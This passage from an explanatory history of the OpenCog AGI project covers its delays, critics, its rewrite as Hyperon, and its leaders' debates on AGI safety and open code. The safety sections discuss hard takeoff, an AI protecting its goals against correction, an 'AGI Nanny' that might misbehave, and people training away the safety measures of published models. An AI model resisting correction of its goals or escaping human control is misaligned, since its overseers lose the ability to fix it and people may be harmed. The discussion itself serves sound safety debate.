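Lack of money explains part of the delay. OpenCog's *Roadmap*, a more detailed plan for 2011 and 2012, said that some milestones, mainly in vision and language, depended on a fundraising drive, but that most of the others were achievable with existing funding. So the developers had probably underestimated the work as well.

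Goertzel was fairly open that OpenCog was unfinished. The main claim in his 2012 overview was about a "completed" system, which he expected to reach human-level intelligence after a modest amount of experience. *From here to AGI*, by Goertzel and Yu, described complex AGI architectures in general as "partially implemented and inadequately tested". These statements are hard to reconcile with his earlier forecast of human-level AGI within three to ten years, unless one expects the untested parts to work more or less as designed. The long roadmap scheduled human-level AGI for a period that ended in 2021, and OpenCog did not reach that goal.

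### What outsiders thought

Detailed outside criticism of the design is scarce. One objection, which Richard Loosemore made about Novamente on a mailing list for AGI researchers, predates OpenCog but applies to the design it inherited. He argued that a reasoning system's intelligence depends mostly on whatever decides which inferences it makes. A system with good rules of inference can still make no useful progress if it has no good way to choose which ones to use. He thought this was a symptom of a deeper problem, so assigning a PhD student to each difficulty separately would not be enough.

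Goertzel's design addressed Loosemore's objection by guiding PLN with attention values and its record of past inferences. But connecting attention allocation to PLN was still on the task list for 2009 to 2011. The objection was therefore reasonable, and only a working system could have settled it.

Two others on the list were friendlier, though neither discussed any results. After Google rejected OpenCog in 2010, John G. Rose wrote that it had by far the most potential of any open-source project to date, and suggested that Google might not have realised its importance. Ian Parker also thought it important, but asked how it related to theorem provers such as Mizar, a system for writing and checking mathematical proofs. He suspected that an Atom could be expressed in Mizar as a concept in set theory.

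Louie, who had tried to use the code, made the sharpest complaint in *Has anyone here ever tried to contribute to the OpenCog project?*, a thread on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. He wrote that huge parts of OpenCog were missing because they belonged to Novamente, and that nobody could compile or run the remaining "empty stubs of code". He accused Goertzel of holding back the key components until someone paid him. Another reader asked whether the public code was useless without Novamente or just lacked some of its features.

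One of OpenCog's leaders called the accusations "spurious and bizzare". He replied that the wiki had detailed instructions for compiling the code and that the team had released all the major features as it ported them in 2008 and 2009. Novamente had written some other features in a hurry for commercial contracts, and these were easier to rewrite than to port. The developers also doubted that Louie had ever tried to contribute, since they found no trace of him on their mailing lists.

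Louie then explained that he was describing the code he had downloaded in November 2009, about a year and a half earlier. It had looked mostly empty, and according to its comments, Novamente had not yet released some pieces. He had seen no sign that anyone outside the team was actively developing it. He had thought of writing to the list but expected condescending replies or requests for money, and he had not noticed the chat room. He added that he would love to support OpenCog and hoped things had improved.

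Two of the developers apologised for their tone. One thanked him for clearing up the matter and said there had been a lot of work since. The leader said the team often received emails from people who could not compile the code, and usually helped them. He accepted that code had continued to arrive from closed projects, but insisted that the missing code had never stopped the core framework from compiling and working.

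Both sides were probably partly right. A framework can compile and run while containing very little AI, and the developers' messages and roadmap confirm that important parts were unfinished in 2008 and 2009. Louie offered no evidence that Goertzel was withholding code for money. Louie's reluctance to ask for help is more interesting, because Dubrovsky had warned about casual contributors a year before Louie downloaded OpenCog. The developers had opened their list by then, but the project evidently still looked closed to Louie.

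In 2014 Goertzel and his colleagues published *Engineering General Intelligence*, which gave outsiders a much fuller account of the design. The second volume alone ran to about 700 pages. In a LessWrong thread titled *Engineering General Intelligence (the OpenCog/CogPrime book)*, a reader who linked to a preprint described OpenCog as a heavyweight in the small field of AGI research. Another participant doubted that the forum could judge the design, because he saw hardly anyone there who could go through it and identify a known technical problem that would make it fail, or a new idea worth a closer look. The first reader agreed that philosophising about AI was pointless without a willingness to learn the details, and wondered about finding a better community. The thread contains almost no discussion of the design, so it is evidence of how few people were equipped to review the book rather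 than of the book's quality.

### The rewrite as Hyperon

Goertzel and his collaborators eventually decided to rebuild most of the software. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) called the old system "OpenCog Classic" and described Hyperon as a mostly new system with the same core theories of mind. They wanted it to be more scalable, easier to use and more mathematically elegant, which implies that they thought the first version fell short on all three. Hyperon has an AtomSpace that can run across many computers and a new programming language, MeTTa. CogPrime remains its "historical default" design for a mind, though researchers can try others.

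Goertzel and his colleagues blamed OpenCog's software more than the ideas behind it. They may be correct, since slow and awkward software would have made the ideas hard to test. But work on the original OpenCog had not confirmed those ideas, so they carried over into Hyperon largely untested.

Development of the old code has nearly stopped. Open Hub rates activity on OpenCog as very low, although it may be tracking an outdated copy of the code. Hyperon is still at an early stage in 2026. Robotics & Automation News reported that SingularityNET, which Goertzel founded to develop decentralised AI, and its partners presented Hyperon's Alpha 1 release at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon. The release, an early version for developers to test, included improvements to the AtomSpace and MeTTa, according to IT Brief UK. SingularityNET said that the release was already fast on tasks with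 sparse data and many patterns, and that later modules would handle denser workloads.

In February 2026, Goertzel developed HyperClaw, which uses Hyperon to coordinate large language models with logical reasoners and other programs, according to Video Highlight's *Hyperclaw*. He and his colleagues had argued in 2023 that large language models were too simple to reach human-level AGI on their own, so HyperClaw uses them as one component among several.

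## Why did its leaders think an open AGI project could be safe?

Goertzel thought the best course was to build weak systems in public, study how they behaved and teach them human values. He believed nobody could guarantee a safe AGI, and OpenCog's leaders never claimed that they could. His critics at the Singularity Institute and on LessWrong doubted that an AI's intelligence would rise slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes.

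### The case for openness in 2008

When the Singularity Institute announced OpenCog, it offered little on safety beyond a promise to think about it. Emerson told supporters that staff were analysing the ethics of open-source AGI, and he acknowledged "obvious risks" as the software became more intelligent. He said the deeper issues could wait. That was right about the early software, but it did not explain why openness would be safe once the software became powerful.

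For a fuller argument, Emerson pointed to *Open Source AI*, a paper that Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was about to present at the AGI-08 conference. Hibbard compared the designers of a superhuman AI to politicians and company directors, who act on behalf of others but may be tempted to serve themselves. The usual protection is to let everyone see what they are doing. AI designers would be acting for all of humanity, so Hibbard wanted their designs to be public.

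Hibbard wanted as many people as possible to look for errors. Yudkowsky hoped to prove that an AI would keep its friendly intentions as it evolved. Hibbard doubted this, because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, and the AI researcher Shane Legg had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve there. Hibbard considered wide scrutiny the best alternative to a proof. Even with a proof, outsiders would need to check it and make sure that the program met its conditions.

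Hibbard accepted that malicious or incompetent people could use open code to build harmful AIs. He argued that competent, well-meaning people would build better ones first and use them to stop the others. He expected gradual progress up to the human level, and then perhaps years or decades before an explosive rise in intelligence, because an AI would have to learn from experience. He thought this would give democratic governments time to respond, and that they would have more resources than anyone else. This defence would largely fail if the rise came quickly.

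Hibbard's evidence came from Vis5D, a 3D visualisation program he had made open source in 1989. None of his fears about releasing it had come true. He called this evidence anecdotal, and a visualisation program is much less useful to malicious people than an AGI would be.

### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel and Pitt set out OpenCog's approach to safety most fully in 2012. They argued that proving an AGI would be friendly would require major advances in mathematics, an exact definition of friendliness, and probably a formal description of the physical world. They also thought a government ban was unlikely, because nobody could draw a clear line between ordinary AI and early AGI. If some countries ignored a ban, they argued, it could leave the work to people who cared less about ethics. They therefore made nine proposals for making a friendly AGI more likely, but didn't estimate how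 much the proposals would help.

Two of these concern the AI's design. The first is to let the AI use every kind of ethical knowledge that people use. People reason from moral principles, remember similar cases, sense how others feel, and act from habit. Goertzel and Pitt matched each of these to a kind of memory in OpenCog. For example, PLN could reason from principles in the AtomSpace, and signs that someone was upset could bring that person's feelings into the system's attentional focus.

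The other design proposal is a stable hierarchy of goals. People drop their goals, pursue conflicting ones, and are often wrong about what they want. Goertzel and Pitt thought it risky to give such a motivational system to something much more powerful than a person. OpenCog would instead have one or more explicit top goals, work out subgoals from them, and devote much of its activity to pursuing them. The top goals would include understanding the other top goals better, so that the system could balance them when they conflicted. Each goal would also be linked to a network of related concepts, which might still push the system in the same direction if the goal itself were removed. The rest of the system's activity would be spontaneous, but the system could check it for likely harm to its goals.

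Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that a system with explicit goals might not follow them. The software they were running was also much simpler than their proposal. Its virtual characters' motivations were based on a theory by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner. The characters had demands for energy, for certainty, which made them explore, and for affiliation, which made them seek company. Even the social drives were "not currently chosen specifically to promote friendliness". Experiments with these characters could therefore show how competing drives affect behaviour, but not whether a goal hierarchy keeps an AI ethical.

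OpenCog's leaders proposed raising the AI somewhat like a child. An AI that had not yet learned to share would learn little from a lesson on the abstract nature of justice. In OpenCog's game world, human players would teach the AI by rewarding or reproaching it and explaining why. The AI would also watch how the players treated one another, so they would have to follow the principles they taught.

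Three of Goertzel and Pitt's proposals concern pace. They argued that the early stages of self-improvement should be fairly slow, and that the AI should have a built-in motivation to consult people before changing itself. They wanted ethical theory to advance alongside the software. They also suggested gaining time with an "AGI Nanny", an AI that would police the world and block more dangerous AI until people understood it better. They recognised that such a system might misbehave, and asked how it could come to power ethically. They also wanted developers to start serious work on AGI sooner.

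The remaining proposals are about society. AGI should be closely linked to the "Global Brain", meaning people, computers and the internet considered as one system. People with opposing views should have better ways to reach agreement online. There should be a community of AGIs with similar ethics, so that the others could correct any member that went wrong. This would work better if the AGIs could understand one another's thoughts, but the OpenCog team had not yet built Psynese, its planned method for translating those thoughts. Goertzel and Pitt also admitted that a community might not stop a member that underwent a hard takeoff, a rise in intelligence too fast for anyone to intervene.

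### Whose values?

An AI with stable goals still needs good ones. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Goertzel and Pitt gave the example of Bob, who often has a strong desire to kill Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. CEV would leave out Bob's desire to kill because he wants to be nonviolent.

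Goertzel's first alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition, would leave out Bob's desire because few people share it and it does not fit a compact, consistent set of human values. People took "aggregated" to mean an average, so he and Pitt came to prefer Coherent Blended Volition (CBV). A blend combines the essential parts of different views into something new, and each side has to agree that enough of its own view has been kept. They modeled CBV on a method in which people with opposing views explore possible futures together in detail. That method had helped to end apartheid peacefully in South Africa.

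Under Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), a highly intelligent program would work out humanity's values, while under Coherent Blended Volition (CBV) people would do this themselves, with software to help them talk. Goertzel and Pitt thought that programming CEV would involve many subtle, subjective choices, and they saw no strong reason to expect people's extrapolated wishes to agree.

CBV leaves the choice of values to people, but some may reject any blend that others would accept, and Goertzel and Pitt gave no rule for deciding when enough people had agreed. Agreement is also much harder to reach among billions of people than among workshop participants, and the technology for reaching it would have to be ready before the first powerful AGI.

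### Would an early start keep progress slow?

Goertzel and Pitt argued that starting early would be safer, because the same ideas would produce slower progress on the computers of the time than on those of ten or twenty years later. Ethical theory could then keep up as AGI advanced gradually. If developers waited, someone with much better hardware and tools might rush ahead.

The argument for starting early is partly right, because slow experiments give developers more time to notice problems. But hardware keeps improving while they work. If a project started in 2012 and took 20 years, its most dangerous stage would run on the computers of 2032. An early start makes that stage safer only if AGI arrives while computers are still fairly slow, or if the early systems teach people enough about safety to make up for the earlier arrival. With open code, anyone with a larger computer can also take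 the design and move faster.

In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Hibbard discussed the more general question of whether to slow AGI research. Muehlhauser, by then the Singularity Institute's executive director, argued that making AI more capable "merely brings forward the date" by which people must solve the safety problems. He hoped to persuade a few leading researchers to change course, which might delay key insights by years or decades. Hibbard thought slowing the work was impossible because businesses, armies and medical researchers all wanted it. He was more worried that a small group would use AI to dominate everyone else.

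If Hibbard was right, stopping OpenCog would have gained little time, but a small project probably couldn't have done much to control the pace by starting early either.

### The "Scary Idea"

In 2010 Goertzel wrote a blog post about his AGI work, and readers filled the comments with warnings. Some hoped that OpenCog would fail so that it would not kill everybody. *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010) responded to the view behind these comments. The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. Goertzel agreed that AGI could do this, but he did not accept that it was likely. He had not found a clear argument for the idea, so he constructed one from four premises, and he thought the argument made sense if one accepted them.

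| Premise | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly to people. | This is reasonably plausible, but great intelligence may bring a sense of connection with others. |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may quickly lose them. | Human values have changed over time and take many forms, so they are fairly robust. |
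| Above a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people could do little to stop it. | It is possible, but very unlikely until an AI has obviously matched a highly intelligent person. Progress to that point will be fairly gradual. |
| Unless the AI is provably friendly, a hard takeoff will very probably lead to one that does not respect people's right to exist. | The odds are unknown and depend on features of the AI that experiments will help to identify. |

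Goertzel also doubted that provable safety was feasible. Physicists might revise the laws that a proof relied on, and nobody knew how to turn "safety" into a precise goal. He suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. His own GOLEM design might allow a proof of safety, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical.

His plan was to build artificial toddlers, game characters and household robots, and to study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Researchers would use the results to develop a theory. Humanity could then decide whether to go further, pause, or build an AGI Nanny. He was more worried about malicious people misusing early AGIs than about a hard takeoff. He also saw a downside to delay, because AGI could cure diseases and help control other dangerous technologies.

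One LessWrong commenter replied that programmers nearly always find bugs in the untested parts of a program, so a self-improving AI would probably have bugs in the parts meant to stop it from killing people. If its goals were wrong, the commenter added, it would not try to fix them. Another answered that developers could increase an AI's intelligence in controlled steps. Someone else warned that too much rigour was also dangerous, because a less careful project would finish first. The point about bugs is a good reason to doubt that roughly the right goals would be enough to make an AI safe, though it does not make extinction nearly certain.

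### The dialogue with Muehlhauser

Muehlhauser and Goertzel returned to the dispute in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). Goertzel complained that people at the institute kept talking about random minds when nobody was proposing to build one. He wanted to build an AI with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, raise it with care and integrate it into society. Muehlhauser conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published an argument for it that he found clear and formal enough. He planned to work through the arguments and write up the ones for whatever he still believed.

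A reader then argued, without relying on random minds, that a hard takeoff would quickly make an AI enormously powerful and that its goals would become fixed as it learned to understand and modify itself. The AI would not discover human values by itself, and if its goals left out anything important to people, the results would be horrible. This argument applies even to an AI raised with care, since its teachers could leave something out. To answer it, Goertzel had to show that a hard takeoff was unlikely, that the AI's goals could still be corrected, or that roughly human values would be good enough.

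In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), the two men argued about whether intelligence affects goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Goertzel thought this might be true in principle but did not matter much. His "Interdependency Thesis" was that, in practice, some goals are much more likely than others at a given level of intelligence. He thought an AI built only to calculate the digits of pi would probably end up with a less "idiotic" goal.

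Muehlhauser could not see why an AI's goal would change. An AI that wants more digits of pi will get fewer if it stops wanting them, so it has a reason to protect its goal. One reader pointed out that some people happily spend their lives on pi. Another thought that neither Muehlhauser nor Goertzel knew which goals were compatible with such great power, so nobody could assume that intelligence would lead towards human values or away from them.

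Goertzel's view is also hard to reconcile with his plan for a stable goal hierarchy. If intelligent systems tend to abandon the goals they start with, OpenCog might abandon friendliness too. His case for safety required intelligent systems to abandon bad goals and keep good ones. He expected this because he intuited that some goals are "out of sync with the Cosmos", but he admitted that he had no rigorous argument for it.

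He strongly believed that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could fully defend only the claim that it might. He thought the institute's intuitions, like his own, were much stronger than its arguments. He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, whereas stopping someone else's takes a very strong argument or a lot of hysteria. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that OpenCog was safe.

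At least one contributor to OpenCog's technology took Yudkowsky seriously. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn recalled a talk by Moshe Looks, the inventor of MOSES, who was by then working on AGI at Google. Looks had told AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky, even if it annoyed them to admit he was right. This report is second-hand, and it is unclear which of Yudkowsky's views Looks meant.

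### Open or closed?

Someone could reject the Scary Idea and still think that AGI code should be secret. Goertzel and Pitt favoured openness, for reasons they called qualitative. They distrusted "self-appointed elite groups" that claim to know what is best for everyone. They also argued that secrecy was not reliable protection, because outsiders could seize a closed project, its leaders could become corrupt, or a member could defect. They added that open code attracts more criticism, quoting the programmers' saying "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." This benefit depends on finding qualified reviewers, and OpenCog received little detailed criticism of its design.

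Goertzel and Pitt accepted that terrorists might copy an open AGI. So far, terrorist groups had made little use of dangerous technologies already in the public domain, apparently because few of their members had the necessary engineering skills. Goertzel and Pitt did not know how far this lack of skills would continue to protect people.

In December 2015, Scott Alexander argued against openness in *Should AI Be Open?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He was writing about OpenAI, which had just promised to share its work, but his argument also applies to OpenCog. In his example, Dr. Good spends years testing an AI before using it, while Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes the design, Dr. Amoral can run it immediately without the tests, so the least careful developer determines how soon the AI is used. Dr. Amoral may be a skilled engineer who doesn't want to hurt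 anyone, so the point about terrorists' lack of skill doesn't answer this objection.

Alexander agreed that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, since the main danger would then be a small group monopolising it. But he took the possibility of a hard takeoff seriously. He also thought tests on an AI as intelligent as a cow would not reliably predict its behaviour once it was superhuman, which is a serious problem for Goertzel's plan to learn ethics from early systems.

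Bostrom took a middle position in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), distinguishing openness about code from openness about safety methods and goals. Sharing code could make a race so close that the winner had no time for safety measures that slowed development. Openness about safety and goals looked beneficial, because outsiders could contribute to the safety work and supervise the project's plans. This second kind of openness would address some of Hibbard's concerns about corruption, but if the code stayed secret, outsiders would have to trust that it matched the published goals.

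In *Transparent AGI*, a 2016 post on his blog The Multiverse According to Ben, Goertzel answered the objection that "bad guys" could misuse an open AGI. He granted that a particular finished AGI might be safer in the hands of a few good people. But he thought an open project would produce a better AGI, because more kinds of people would work on it and commercial goals would not bias them. He thought secrecy would make more sense if AGI depended on one simple trick, but he expected it to need many components and years of work, in which case the details would leak anyway. He did not claim to have a "simple, knockout argument" for openness.

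### Goertzel's position in 2026

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), Goertzel still favours open development but warns that publishing an AI model is not enough, because anyone who downloads it can train away its safety measures. He wants to run Hyperon, OpenCog's successor, on a decentralised network with shared knowledge and many cooperating agents. People could copy the code but not the running network, so he expects a lone copy to fall behind. He also thinks Hyperon is easier to inspect than a large language model, because people can read PLN's chains of reasoning and the programs that MOSES produces.

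Goertzel contrasts this with the positions of two leading AI companies. He says Anthropic wants the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, with developers in several countries able to verify that the others have stopped. He says OpenAI wants to keep going, with the United States in the lead and defensive uses of AI growing faster than offensive ones. Goertzel objects that a pause can be verified only if AGI needs huge, easily identifiable computing centres, and that American leadership would not stop the technology from spreading.

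Hyperon is meant to run on ordinary computers. If it led to AGI, it would help remove the bottleneck that makes a pause possible, so people who favour a pause have a reason to see the project as part of the danger. Goertzel predicts that the technology will spread anyway, but his own work could help make that happen.

Goertzel also acknowledges that a state might rebuild enough of the network's advantages elsewhere, and that rich participants might gain control of its governance. He adds that terrorists might be able to make a biological weapon using an AGI with a tenth of the network's general intelligence, in which case the main network's lead would not help much. He replies that secrecy does not reliably prevent this either, because spies can steal an AGI and engineers can work out how to copy it.
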